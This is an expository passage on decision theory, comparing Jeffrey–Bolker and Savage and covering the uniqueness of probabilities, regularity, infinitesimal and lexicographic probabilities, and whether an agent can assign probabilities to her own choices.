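Bolker had a reason besides convenience for leaving out events that seem impossible. In a 1974 paper that Herrmann quotes, he calls it unreasonable to demand preferences about events or lotteries that the decision-maker feels cannot occur, and he adds that this objection could equally have been named after Jeffrey. In the 1967 paper, he applies the idea to the formula for U, where he sees no danger of dividing by zero because the agent chooses which states and events go into the model and will not consider those that seem impossible to her.

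The objection covers both events and lotteries. The part about lotteries matters more against Savage, because of acts like the one that makes war depend on rain.

Jeffrey's agent does rank a proposition that looks similar, "either it rains and there is war, or it stays dry and there is peace". Suppose her probability for rain is 0.6 and her probability for war is 0.001, whatever the weather. The proposition has a probability of about 0.4, almost all of which comes from dry, peaceful days. If she learned that it was true, she would put the chance of war at about 0.15%. Under Savage's act it would be 60%. The proposition does not make war depend on the weather, so she can rank it without changing her mind about either, because "and", "or" and "not" only recombine what she already believes.

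### A disjunction is not a bet

As a result, a principle that looks obvious for bets fails for propositions. By this principle, if you prefer a billion dollars to fine weather, you should prefer a lottery between war and a billion dollars to one between war and fine weather, as long as the chance of war is the same in both. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory, where the agent ranks lotteries with given probabilities, this is the *independence* axiom. In Savage's theory, it follows from the first two postulates and the assumption that the agent ranks all the relevant acts.

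The corresponding principle for propositions would be that if you prefer V to Z, you prefer "X or V" to "X or Z", for any X incompatible with both. Herrmann uses an example about war, weather and money to show why an agent could reasonably violate it. The following illustrative numbers are for the case where the three propositions are incompatible.

| | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| X: nuclear war next week | 0.001 | −1,000 |
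| Z: fine weather next week | 0.5 | 1 |
| V: a billion dollars in the post | 0.000001 | 100 |

The agent prefers V to Z. But

U(X or Z) = (0.001 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × 1) / 0.501 ≈ −1.0

U(X or V) = (0.001 × (−1,000) + 0.000001 × 100) / 0.001001 ≈ −999

so she much prefers "war or fine weather" to "war or a billion dollars". She is right to. If she learned that there would be either war or fine weather, she would expect fine weather and put the chance of war at about 0.2%. If she learned that there would be either war or a billion dollars in the post, she would be 99.9% sure of war.

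Savage can keep the chance of war constant by making war depend on a coin toss. War on heads and fine weather on tails is worth −499.5, while war on heads and a billion dollars on tails is worth −450, so the agent prefers the second. But this requires that a coin toss be able to start a war and to deliver a billion dollars. In Jeffrey's theory, propositions keep their own probabilities when the agent combines them, so nobody can stipulate that the chance of war is one half.

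Broome concludes that Averaging is much weaker than independence, an axiom many decision theorists reject. Independence also puts a mixture of two prospects between them, but it does so for every pair of weights, and it implies much more. Mongin and Baccelli agree that Averaging resembles the least controversial part of Savage's sure-thing principle, but they object that Averaging also bans propositions of probability zero, which Savage allows.

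### How improbable is a rare event?

Savage's theorem gives the agent exactly one probability function. Bolker's does not. His uniqueness theorem states that P′ and v′ represent the same preferences as P and v exactly when

v′ = av + bP and P′ = cv + dP,

for numbers a, b, c and d with ad − bc > 0, cv(T) + d = 1, and cv(A) + dP(A) > 0 for every A except F.

Broome simplifies this by setting the desirability of T to zero in every representation. T is certain to be true, so its desirability is that of the agent's situation as she now sees it, and zero means that a piece of news is neither good nor bad. Then b = 0 and d = 1, which leaves

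P′(A) = P(A) + cv(A) = P(A) · (1 + cU(A)) and U′(A) = aU(A) / (1 + cU(A)),

where a is positive and 1 + cU(A) must be positive for every A that the agent ranks.

Suppose an agent's desirabilities range from −10 to 10, and a rare disaster has a probability of 0.001 and a desirability of −10. Then c can be any number strictly between −0.1 and 0.1. The table shows three representations of her preferences, with a = 1.

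| | c = 0.09 | c = 0 | c = −0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the disaster | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0019 |
| Desirability of the disaster | −100 | −10 | −5.3 |
| Product of the two | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

She would rank every proposition the same way in all three cases. Her preferences determine how much the disaster contributes to the average, but not how much of that contribution comes from its probability and how much from its badness. One theorist could attribute to her a probability for the disaster nineteen times as high as another does, and nothing in her ranking would show which of them was right. A third could make the probability as small as he liked by bringing c closer to 0.1.

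He could not make it zero, because in every representation F has probability zero and everything else has a positive probability. Her preferences therefore determine what she has excluded, but not how close to zero the probability of a very good or very bad possibility is.

The formula also shows which comparisons of likelihood are the same in every representation. If the agent does not care how a coin lands, so that news about it has a desirability of 0, the probabilities of its outcomes do not change. If two disasters are equally bad, the factor 1 + cU is the same for both, so the ratio of their probabilities is fixed too. But how the disaster compares with the coin depends on the representation. Ten heads in a row have a probability of about 0.00098, and the disaster is slightly more likely than that in the middle column of the table and much less likely in the left-hand column.

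Savage would settle the matter by asking whether she would rather win a prize if the disaster happens or if the coin lands heads ten times. Jeffrey and Bolker gave up asking questions of this kind. Broome reports that both explained the looseness of their probabilities by saying that other theories have more preferences to work with, including preferences about gambles that could not exist. With fewer preferences to work with, one can infer the agent's beliefs less precisely.

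This makes no difference to an agent who simply chooses the most desirable of her options, since she makes the same choice under every representation. But it matters for Savage's formula, which multiplies the probability of a state by the desirability of that state together with a consequence. When the representation changes, the changes in these two factors usually don't cancel. Mongin and Baccelli raise this objection against Richard Bradley, who tries to recover Savage's theory as a special case of Jeffrey's in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017). Causal decision theory has the same problem, since it also weights states by probabilities that are not conditional on the act.

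### Two ways to fix the probabilities

One remedy is to require that desirability, U, has no upper or lower limit. Any c other than zero would then make 1 + cU negative somewhere, so c must be 0 and the probabilities are unique.

Savage's agent could not adopt this remedy, because P6 and P7 imply that her utilities are bounded. If they were unbounded, one could design a lottery like the St Petersburg game, in which a prize worth 2 has probability 1/2, a prize worth 4 has probability 1/4, and so on. Each prize adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. Jeffrey's agent does not have to rank this lottery unless she thinks it could exist. She can believe in ever better or worse possibilities if their probabilities shrink fast enough to keep her expected utility finite. Continuity doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to sequences whose limit she ranks. If the possibilities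 shrink to nothing, their limit is F, which she does not rank.

Such an agent's preferences are hard to describe. She cannot regard any proposition as the best or the worst possible, but Broome points out that this is also true of some agents with bounded desirabilities. He finds Jeffrey's exact criterion intuitively opaque. Mongin and Baccelli consider the requirement artificial and object that it is stated in terms of the numbers instead of the preferences. The requirement also excludes some agents who seem reasonable. If Hyperion is certain that nothing could be worse than Tartarus, he can use this remedy only if he adds to his model horrors that he thinks are impossible.

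The other remedy is to ask the agent what she believes. James Joyce adds a ranking of propositions by likelihood to the ranking by preference, and requires the two to fit together. Arif Ahmed (2014) instead adds judgements that two propositions are equally likely. Either addition gives a unique P, and a U that is unique apart from its zero point and unit, as in Savage's theory. In the example above, if the agent judges the disaster exactly as likely as some sequence of coin tosses that she does not care about, that one judgement fixes c and leaves only one representation.

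Mongin and Baccelli think this remedy has a theoretical drawback, because decision theorists have traditionally derived belief from preference alone. This objection is serious for a constructivist but not for a realist, who can use beliefs as evidence in their own right. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, holds that trying to reduce the laws of rational belief to those of rational desire is a mistake, partly because it makes theorists impose too much structure on preferences. The second remedy also fits austerity better, since asking which of two possible events is more likely does not require either of them to cause anything.

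Herrmann assumes for the rest of his dissertation that some such condition holds. He leaves open how much of his account depends on the probability being unique.

### Is the algebra too much to ask?

Jeffrey's agent ranks fewer strange objects than Savage's, but still infinitely many. She needs a preference between any two propositions, including ones too detailed for anybody to think of. Mongin and Baccelli argue that this limits what Bolker's theorem applies to, and that users of Savage-style theories can choose among many variants, including some for finitely many states. Versions of Bolker's theorem exist for finite algebras, but they show only that suitable probabilities and utilities exist and don't establish how far these are unique.

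Joyce replies that we should read the conditions on the algebra as requirements of *extendibility*. A rational agent does not need to have all these preferences, but it must be possible to extend the ones she has to a complete atomless algebra without breaking the other axioms. For example, a theorist can divide any proposition further by adding a series of coin tosses that the agent does not care about.

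Joyce does not think this defense works for Savage's constant acts or for the "mitigators" in Peter Fishburn's theory. A mitigator is an act that cancels out whatever is good or bad about the circumstances. It might leave you indifferent between an asteroid that destroys all life in five minutes and a thousand years of peace and happiness. A rational person need not extend her preferences to include such an act, because nothing could have that effect.

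This is a good answer for an agent who has never considered the coin tosses but thinks they could happen. It does not help an agent who is certain that the world could be only finitely many ways. To extend her algebra, the theorist must divide at least one of her worlds into two possibilities, although she is certain there is no such difference. For her, Bolker's theorem requires the same kind of addition that he objected to in other theories.

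The assumption that she can compare any two propositions is easier to relax, and Joyce thinks we should ultimately drop it. In the comments on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a reply to a question about incomplete preferences recommends Bradley's work on agents who have no settled attitude to some propositions. That work uses a framework close to Jeffrey and Bolker's.

### News, options and choices

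The theory ranks propositions by how welcome they would be as news, and good news is not always a good choice. Broome discusses a prisoner's dilemma between twins who think alike. If both act nicely, each gets 5. If both act nastily, each gets 1. If only one acts nastily, she gets 7 and her sister gets 0. Suppose you care only about yourself and think there is a 90% chance that your twin will do the same as you. Then

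U(nice) = 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5

U(nasty) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6

although acting nastily gets you more whatever your twin does. Most people think that you should therefore act nastily, since your choice is evidence of what she will do but does not affect it. Broome thinks the same problem arises when someone decides whether to join a union, if other people are likely to decide as she does.

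Broome answers by treating the theory as one of valuation instead of decision. It would be better for you if you acted nicely, in the sense that you would have good reason to be pleased to learn that you were going to. The theory captures this sense of "better", which causal decision theory leaves out. If he is right, the example is an objection to choosing acts by their news value, but not to the algebra or the exclusion of F.

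A rule for choosing also needs a list of options, and the theory doesn't provide one. In the table above, "Hyperion is stronger" is worth 10,450 and "Hyperion flees" is worth 500. Hyperion would much rather learn the first, but of the two, he can bring about only the second. Jeffrey defines an act as a proposition that the agent has the power to make true if he pleases, but nothing in the algebra, the probabilities or the desirabilities picks out these propositions. Herrmann criticizes the theory for this lack of richness, and Jeffrey wrote that deliberation includes identifying one's options.

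Recent work still specifies the options separately. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, use Jeffrey and Bolker's framework to study agents who discover finer distinctions among their options. For example, an arborist and a baker fighting over a rare orange might notice that "divide the orange" includes giving the seeds to the arborist and the rind to the baker. An atomless algebra is useful here because any act can be divided into more specific ones. But the model includes a list of acts in addition to the algebra, probability function and utility function. This list can be finite even though the algebra is infinite, since an agent may be able to think about differences she cannot control.

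Herrmann wants to describe how an agent could come to see herself as having a choice, and he tries to derive her options from the way her probabilities respond to her desires. One could object that every decision theory takes its options as given and only has to rank them, which is reasonable if the aim is to advise someone who already knows what she can do.

### What would have happened otherwise

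Excluding impossible propositions also removes some that people seem to need. Suppose Hyperion is certain that Apollo will not attack his palace, because Hyperion would bring the roof down on Apollo if he did. Hyperion's certainty depends on what would happen if Apollo attacked. But "Apollo attacks" is true in none of Hyperion's worlds, so an austere model has no proposition to which his plan to bring down the roof could apply, and it includes his certainty without the reason for it.

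Mongin and Baccelli consider the ban on events of probability zero a serious defect, because such events matter in game theory and for a single agent who makes a series of decisions and may be surprised along the way. Siniscalchi's *Foundations for Structural Preferences* (2026) builds a theory around what he calls implausible events, which the agent thinks unlikely but still possible. These events initially have probability zero, but they can influence what she chooses before she learns whether they have happened.

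The ban causes a further problem when several people share a model. Broome needs a single algebra for everyone in society, so he has to assume that they all assign probability zero to the same propositions. If Apollo thinks there may be angels and Hyperion is certain there are none, "there are angels" is F for Hyperion but not for Apollo.

Herrmann accepts losing only those counterfactuals that depend on events of probability zero. Joyce formulates causal decision theory using *imaging*, which evaluates an act by moving the probability of each world to the most similar worlds in which the agent performs that act. Herrmann allows imaging because Joyce applies it only to propositions with positive probability. But Joyce wants to go further and let the agent compare acts she is certain she will not perform, so he takes conditional probabilities as basic.

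A defender of austerity can say that Hyperion has misdescribed his beliefs. If he has a plan for responding to an attack by Apollo, perhaps he regards an attack as very improbable rather than impossible. He can then give it a probability of one in a billion and keep both the attack and the plan in his model.

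## Regularity: give every possibility a positive probability

Bolker's axioms imply that an agent gives a positive probability to everything she ranks. Many philosophers and statisticians think rationality requires something similar, whatever theory of preference one accepts. Their principle, *regularity*, is that a rational agent never gives probability zero to anything she regards as possible.

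In *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, Easwaran (2014) defines "possible" relative to the agent, as Herrmann does, so someone who is certain that there are no angels can give their existence probability zero without violating regularity. The statistician Dennis Lindley was stricter. He advised people to reserve probability zero for logical falsehoods and probability one for logical truths. He called this "Cromwell's rule", after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to think it possible that they were mistaken. An austere agent who is certain that there are no angels can therefore satisfy Easwaran's version of regularity while breaking Lindley's.

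Under both regularity and the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, P(A) > 0 for every A in the algebra except F. Regularists achieve this by raising probabilities, while Jeffrey and Bolker shrink the algebra. Suppose Hyperion admits that Apollo could fall asleep during the fight, but gives this probability zero. A regularist would tell him to raise the probability. A Jeffrey–Bolker theorist cannot represent Hyperion's state of mind, and must treat Apollo's falling asleep as either slightly probable or impossible.

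### Learning and betting

David Lewis argued for regularity in two short paragraphs in 1980. He wanted a rational agent to be able to learn any proposition that is true in some world. When she learns B, she replaces her probability for each A with

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B),

which is undefined if P(B) = 0. Lewis concluded that an agent who has no evidence yet should give every proposition except the empty one a positive probability. He added that otherwise she would refuse to believe some propositions whatever the evidence.

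Easwaran replies that we don't have to define conditional probability as a ratio. Karl Popper took it as basic and required only that P(A | B) · P(B) = P(A and B). Suppose a dart is thrown at random at a line from 0 to 1, and you learn that it landed on exactly 0.3 or exactly 0.7. The ratio is 0/0, but Popper's axioms let you give each point a probability of one half. So Lewis has shown that an agent needs some way to learn improbable things, but not that she needs positive probabilities to do it.

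Abner Shimony and John Kemeny had already given a different argument in 1955, based on betting. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent considers fair but that is certain to lose her money overall. Avoiding Dutch books requires her to obey the ordinary rules of probability. Shimony and Kemeny proposed a stronger requirement, which they called *strict coherence*. It says that she should not consider a set of bets fair if she could lose on it but could not win. *Strict Coherence on Many-Valued Events* proves that strict coherence is equivalent to a regularity condition of Rudolf Carnap's, even when events can be partly true.

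Molnar (2017) gives an example in *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility*. A friend asks you to roll a fair die. If it lands on its edge, you pay him $1,000, and otherwise nothing happens. You should obviously refuse. But if landing on an edge has probability zero, taking the bet and refusing it both have an expected utility of zero, so they rank equally under expected utility theory.

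A real die has a tiny chance of stopping on its edge, perhaps against a wall, so you can refuse this bet using ordinary probabilities. Other cases are harder to handle this way. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) proves that if no regular probability function fits an agent's probabilities, someone can always construct a set of bets on which she might lose and cannot win. This can happen even if none of her probabilities is zero. Suppose she gives a probability of one half to the dart landing at or below 0.5, and the same probability to it landing strictly below 0.5. If each bet pays £10, she will sell a bet on the first for £5 and buy a bet on the second for £5. She loses £10 if the dart lands on exactly 0.5 and breaks even otherwise.

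Easwaran accepts that these bets are bad but denies that the agent has to consider them fair. Given her probabilities, she should buy below a certain price and sell above it. At exactly that price, she can use other information to decide, such as the fact that she might lose and cannot win. The original Dutch book argument still works if she can refuse bets at that price. When a set of bets guarantees a loss, a bookmaker can make each price slightly more attractive to her and still guarantee that she loses. He cannot do this with the die, because if he pays her anything to take the bet, she might gain from it.

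Easwaran suspects that most defenders of regularity believe it for a simpler reason. Zero is the lowest possible degree of belief, so it should mean that something cannot happen. The dart could land on 0.3, but it could not land on both 0.3 and 0.7, and surely you are more confident of the first than of the second. He agrees, but points out that a model of your beliefs includes the set of worlds you consider possible as well as the probabilities. He suggests counting p as more likely than q if P(p) > P(q), or if p is true in every world where q is true and in some others as well. The impossible proposition then ranks below every other proposition, including the many others that have probability zero.

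This rule does not imply that the dart is more likely to land on 0.5 or 0.6 than on 0.3, because neither set of points contains the other. Easwaran also considers comparing the probabilities of p and q given that p or q is true, which gives the right result here if the three points are equally likely. But Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, gives a counterexample to both of Easwaran's suggestions and to related ones by Bruno de Finetti and Alan Hájek. Thong argues that these suggestions correctly rank possible events above impossible ones but give wrong results in other cases.

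### Too many possibilities

Real-valued probabilities cannot satisfy regularity if there are too many mutually exclusive possibilities to put in a list, even an infinite one. The probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up to at most 1, so fewer than n of these events can each have a probability above 1/n. Every positive real number is above 1/n for some whole number n. You could therefore list all the events with positive probability by starting with those above 1/2, then adding those above 1/3, and so on, because each step adds only finitely many events.

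A set whose members can all appear in such a list is *countable*. Georg Cantor proved that the points on a line are not countable, so almost all of the points where the dart could land get probability zero, however you distribute your probabilities. This argument uses only finite additivity, so the problem also arises under Savage's weaker rules for probability.

If you think the dart is equally likely to land anywhere, then every point has probability zero. For every n, the point 0.3 lies in an interval of length 1/n, so its probability is at most 1/n. The probability that a fair coin tossed forever always lands heads is also zero. It is at most 1/2ⁿ for every n, because the first n tosses would all have to land heads.

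Easwaran's most realistic example is the exact value of a physical constant, which a reader also raised against the formal version of austerity. A physicist may consider a whole range of values possible. This example avoids the objection that darts have no exact centres and that nobody tosses coins forever. Space and time might turn out to be discrete, but that doesn't help unless she is certain that they are. An agent who is certain that the world could be only finitely many ways can satisfy regularity with ordinary numbers, but most people are not certain of this.

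### Numbers smaller than every fraction

Lewis and Brian Skyrms answered that probabilities do not have to be real numbers. They could include *infinitesimals*, which are greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every positive integer n.

In the 1960s Abraham Robinson showed that infinitesimals are logically consistent. The proof starts with all the true sentences about real numbers in a formal language whose variables range over numbers but not over arbitrary sets of them. It then adds a new name, c, and the sentences "c > 0", "c < 1", "c < 1/2", "c < 1/3" and so on. Any finite selection of these sentences is true of the ordinary numbers if c is a small enough positive number. The compactness theorem of logic implies that the whole collection has a model if every finite selection does. In that model c is infinitesimal, as are 2c and c², while 1/c is infinitely large. The numbers in the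 model are called *hyperreals*, and they obey all the usual rules of arithmetic.

A positive infinitesimal is smaller than 1/n for every whole number n, so the counting argument does not apply to infinitesimal probabilities. Bernstein and Wattenberg showed in 1969 how to give every point on a line a positive probability by dividing the line into an infinitely large number of segments.

Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that infinitesimals do not help with the coin. Suppose one coin is tossed every second, starting now, and another is tossed every second, starting one second later. Let

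- A₁ be the event that the first coin always lands heads,
- A₂ be the event that the first coin lands heads on every toss after its first, and
- B be the event that the second coin always lands heads.

A₁ and B each describe a fair coin landing heads on every toss, and it should not matter when the tossing starts, so P(A₁) = P(B). A₂ and B describe tosses of two fair coins at exactly the same moments, so P(B) = P(A₂). But A₁ requires one more head than A₂, so P(A₁) = ½ P(A₂). Together, these equations give P(A₁) = ½ P(A₁), so P(A₁) = 0. The argument uses only arithmetic, so it applies to hyperreals as well.

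A regularist has to reject one of the two equalities. According to Easwaran, Ruth Weintraub denies that P(A₁) = P(B). Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson’s coin-flipping argument*, argues against the premise that events with the same structure must be equally probable. Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018), in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, reply to Williamson as part of a general defence of infinitesimals. In their theory, only the impossible event has probability zero, and probabilities add up over infinite collections of any size. Since A₁ is a proper part of A₂, A₁ must then be less probable, so B cannot have the same probability as both.

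This is consistent, but it means that two fair coins can have different probabilities of always landing heads because one starts a second later, or that two series of tosses at the same moments can have different probabilities for no physical reason. Easwaran thinks our intuitions support only a weaker claim than Williamson's equalities, that B is neither more nor less likely than A₁ or A₂. If B cannot be compared with either of them, A₂ can still be more likely than A₁. But any two hyperreal probabilities can be compared, so using them forces the agent to distinguish between events in likelihood even when she sees no difference.

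Benci and colleagues can describe a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number. Each ticket has the same infinitesimal chance of winning, and the chances add up to 1. Savage's theory allows an agent who gives every state probability zero to be indifferent between getting nothing and an act that pays 1/n in state n. If she instead gives every state an infinitesimal probability, the act has positive expected utility and she prefers it.

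### Which infinitesimal?

It is also hard to say which infinitesimal an event's probability should be. For the endless run of heads, one could imagine that the tosses continue past all the ordinary numbers, up to some infinitely large number N. The probability that all N tosses land heads should be 1/2ᴺ, and this would require all the ordinary tosses to land heads too, so P(A₁) must be at least 1/2ᴺ. But Easwaran shows that for any infinitesimal we can choose an N that makes 1/2ᴺ larger. The argument would therefore prove that every infinitesimal is too small to be P(A₁), while every positive real number is too large. It fails because the set of ordinary whole numbers cannot be defined within Robinson's model. If it could, induction within the model would prove that there are no infinitely large whole numbers. So the probability of an event that concerns exactly the ordinary tosses cannot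 be calculated in the model.

Hájek calls infinitesimal probabilities "ineffable" because nobody can pick out the one that belongs to a given event. That may be too strong. As Easwaran notes, Kanovei and Shelah proved in 2004 that, given the axiom of choice, one can define a particular system of hyperreals. Easwaran argues instead that no physical agent could have hyperreal degrees of belief in ordinary propositions. He assumes that an agent's beliefs depend on physical facts and that real numbers are enough to describe those facts. Hyperreal degrees of belief would then require a function from real numbers to hyperreals. Without the axiom of choice, standard set theory cannot prove that such a function exists, and Easwaran finds it implausible that the relation between brains and beliefs is so complex.

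Decision theory already idealises agents, but Easwaran thinks hyperreal beliefs are a different kind of idealisation. Assuming perfect memory removes a limit that real agents have, much as physics sometimes ignores friction, whereas hyperreal beliefs add a structure that nothing physical has. This should worry anyone who wants to model an agent as part of nature. It is less of a problem for a theorist who treats infinitesimals only as a convenient way to describe beliefs, which Easwaran allows. But then the exact values mean nothing, and the theorist has to say which differences between them are real.

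### Making the points disappear

The standard example for Bolker's theorem, the regions of a line, shows another way to ensure that only the impossible has probability zero. Mathematicians use the same construction for other probability functions, and count A and B as one element when

P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) = 0.

The result is a *measure algebra*. For a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere from 0 to 1, probability is length, so:

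- "The dart lands on 0.3" is the same element as the impossible proposition, F.
- "The dart lands at 0.3 or below" and "the dart lands below 0.3" are the same element, with probability 0.3.
- "The dart lands on a fraction" is also F. There are infinitely many fractions, but one can list them and cover them with intervals whose total length is as small as one likes.
- "The dart lands at 0.3 or below" and "the dart lands at 0.4 or below" remain different elements, because the interval between 0.3 and 0.4 has length 0.1.

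Every element except F now has a positive probability and can be divided into two halves that also have positive probabilities, so the algebra is atomless. The counting argument against regularity also shows that any collection of mutually exclusive elements other than F is countable. Since countable disjunctions always exist in this algebra, it follows that all other disjunctions exist too, so the algebra is complete, as Bolker's theorem requires.

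The drawback is that the algebra contains regions but no points, so no proposition in the agent's model specifies exactly where the dart lands. "It lands on 0.3" is F, as is the corresponding proposition for every other point. A disjunction of any number of Fs is still F, yet "the dart lands somewhere" is T, because the agent is certain that the dart will land on the line.

In the comments on the 2025 post by Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, readers disagreed about what this achieves. One objected that events of probability zero can happen. Another replied that Andrei Kolmogorov's atomless system, mentioned in a footnote to the post, rules out such events. The first asked how atomlessness could make it logically impossible for an event of probability zero to happen. The second suggested that both features might follow from Kolmogorov's axioms, but admitted they had only skimmed the paper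 and didn't see how it worked.

The first reader was right to be suspicious, because atomlessness does not guarantee that every possibility has positive probability. Suppose the line runs from 0 to 2, but the dart always lands below 1. Let the propositions be the regions made of finitely many intervals that include their left ends and exclude their right ends. Any of these can be divided further, so the algebra is atomless, but "the dart lands between 1 and 2" has probability zero without being F. Atomlessness is not necessary either, since the algebra for a fair die has atoms, and all of them have positive probabilities. Treating events that differ by probability zero as the same event is what removes every zero-probability event except F.

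Kolmogorov gave probability theory its standard axioms in 1933, with events as sets of points. In a 1948 paper that Jeffrey later translated into English, he proposed starting with events instead. He considered points an artificial addition to the theory, because we begin with events such as "the dart lands in the left third" and arrive at points only by repeatedly dividing them. He also thought it a defect of the standard axioms that they let a nonempty event have probability zero. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein think atomlessness suits a naturalistic view of the agent, and credit Kolmogorov with part of the explanation.

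The agent's beliefs determine whether the measure algebra eliminates possible events of probability zero or only hides them. If she regards "exactly 0.3" as a mathematical fiction, because no measurement could distinguish it from a small region around 0.3, her model leaves out nothing that she reasons about. But if she thinks the dart's position has an exact value, she considers it possible that the value is 0.3, and the model treats this as the same event as "there are angels". The model then satisfies the formal version of austerity but sacrifices richness. She can keep some exact values in the model by giving them positive probabilities, as a physicist might do for the hypothesis that the exponent in a force law is exactly 2, but she can do this for only countably many values.

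She can't distinguish the two bets on the dart if she uses the measure algebra. It treats "at 0.5 or below" and "below 0.5" as the same proposition, so selling a bet on the first and buying a bet on the second looks like doing nothing. But she still owes £10 if the dart lands on 0.5.

### Letting negligible events break ties

Other theorists keep events of probability zero and let them affect choices between acts that are otherwise equally good. Kemeny described a way to do this in the paper where he argued for strict coherence. The agent has a sequence of probability functions instead of just one, and every possibility gets a positive probability from at least one of them. To find a conditional probability given an event B, she uses the first function that gives B a positive probability.

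In 1991, Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel derived a decision theory of this kind from preferences. In *lexicographic expected utility*, an agent compares acts the way a dictionary orders words. She starts with their expected utilities under her first probability function. If these are equal, she uses the next function, and so on. For Molnar's die, the first function could give each face a probability of 1/6, and the second could give the edge a probability of 1. The table counts each dollar as one unit of utility.

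| | Expected utility, first function | Expected utility, second function |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the bet | 0 | 0 |
| Take the bet for nothing | 0 | −1,000 |
| Take the bet for a penny | 0.01 | −999.99 |

She refuses the bet for nothing, because the second function breaks the tie. But she would take it for a penny, even if the die's landing on its edge meant her death, because no loss on the second level can outweigh a gain on the first. Williamson used a similar example against giving probability 1 to anything uncertain. If you did, you should be willing to sell, for a penny, a bet on which you are tortured if you are wrong. Easwaran replies that the same argument would also rule out ordinary probabilities close enough to 1. His reply seems right, but it makes the die less persuasive as an argument for lexicographic utility, because it is not clear why refusing the bet for nothing should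 matter so much if she would take it for a penny.

*Nonstandard expected utility* allows more compromise. It uses a single expected utility, but the probabilities and utilities can be hyperreal. If the edge has an infinitesimal probability ε, taking the bet for nothing is worth −1,000ε, so the agent refuses. Adding a penny makes it worth 0.01 − 1,000ε, which is positive, so she accepts. But if landing on the edge means an infinitely large loss of 1/ε, the expected loss is 1, which exceeds the penny, so she refuses.

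Molnar tries to derive this theory from preferences by changing only one of Savage's postulates, P6. He imagines someone who violates it because she would risk her life for a penny only if the odds were literally infinite. He therefore lets her divide the states into infinitely many events, instead of the finitely many that P6 requires. He claims that her preferences then determine a unique hyperreal probability function, which takes infinitesimal values.

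The theorem cannot be correct as stated. Every agent who satisfies Savage's postulates also satisfies Molnar's weaker ones, but none of her events can have an infinitesimal probability. For any event that she does not treat as null, she could divide the states into some number n of equally likely events, each less likely than that event. The event's probability must therefore be above 1/n. Molnar's short proof relies on the principle that hyperreals share the formal properties of real numbers, which does not show that weakening P6 produces infinitesimals. His examples still explain why someone might want such a theory.

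Cruz Sanchez (2016), in *Generalized Subjective Lexicographic Expected Utility Representation*, extends the lexicographic theory to infinitely many levels, partly for use in game theory, where players need to consider moves they do not expect anyone to make. He gives the agent a separate preference ordering for each event she might learn has happened. If she learns that something extremely unlikely has happened, she moves down to the first level on which it has a positive probability and maximises expected utility there. She can also be more cautious on some levels than on others, for instance when she faces a catastrophe. His axioms require her to prefer some options to others given any event except the empty one, so every possibility has a positive probability on some level.

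Lehmann objects in *Generalized Qualitative Probability* that Savage's agent cannot treat an event as null relative to one event but not to another. In his theory, A is negligible compared with B if the agent's preferences given "A or B" are the same as her preferences given B. One of his models gives every nonempty event a positive probability, which may be infinitesimal. The agent prefers one act to another only if the difference in expected utility is not infinitesimal. She is therefore indifferent to Molnar's bet before the roll, as Savage's agent is, but given that the die has landed on its edge, she prefers not to have taken it. So an agent can have definite preferences about what to do if a negligible event happens, even though that event doesn't affect her preferences beforehand.

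## Whether an agent can assign probabilities to her own choices

In the Jeffrey–Bolker table, Hyperion gave a probability of 10% to his fighting Apollo. Richness requires him to have some probability for this, because whether he will fight is one of the things he thinks about. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi deny that he can have one while he is still deciding. Levi's phrase for this is "deliberation crowds out prediction." Other people can still forecast his choice, and he can forecast theirs.

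### Spohn's principle

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, holds that no adequate model of a decision may contain the agent's probabilities for her own acts, even implicitly. He defines an act as something completely under her control in the model. Walking across town is an act if the model leaves out everything that might stop her. If the model includes each stage of the walk, she can be uncertain whether she will arrive, so the walk is no longer an act.

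The principle removes more than the acts. Suppose an event E has one probability if the agent does H and another if she does not. Then anyone who knows these two probabilities and her overall probability for E can work out her probability for H:

P(H) = [P(E) − P(E | not H)] / [P(E | H) − P(E | not H)].

Hyperion's probability for ending up in Tartarus is 0.97 if he fights and 0 if he flees. If his overall probability for Tartarus is 0.097, he must give fighting a probability of 0.097/0.97 = 0.1. Spohn accepts the consequence that Hyperion has no overall probability for Tartarus, only a probability given that he fights and another given that he flees.

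Spohn therefore rejects Jeffrey's theory and prefers an early model of Peter Fishburn's, which assigns probabilities to the consequences of each act but not to the act itself. He thinks act probabilities are irrelevant to choice. An agent needs to know what each act would lead to and how much she would like it, and she then does what she likes best, "be its probability as it may". Spohn also wants decision models to contain only beliefs and desires that show up in an agent's choices or preferences, and nobody could infer act probabilities from those.

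### Two bets at the same odds

Spohn also argues from betting. Suppose a bet costs C and pays S if it rains. For small sums, the bet is worth taking if the probability of rain is above C/S. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain should pay 4 for a bet that pays 16 and 2 for one that pays 8, because C/S is 0.25 in both cases, which is below 0.3.

Bets on one's own acts work differently. Wlodek Rabinowicz explains the reasoning in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), though he rejects Spohn's conclusion. Suppose an agent can do A or B, B is worth 10 more to her than A, and somebody offers her a bet on A.

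| Bet on A | C/S | Net gain if she does A | A with the bet, compared with B | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 4, pays 16 | 0.25 | 12 | 2 better | Takes the bet and does A |
| Costs 2, pays 8 | 0.25 | 6 | 4 worse | Refuses the bet and does B |

If C/S measured her probability for A, the first bet would show that this probability was at least 0.25, and the second that it was at most 0.25. Varying the odds doesn't help, because she would accept any bet with a net gain above 10 and refuse any with a net gain below 10. She doesn't risk losing the price of a bet, since she decides whether she wins. Spohn concludes that no betting rate expresses a probability for A.

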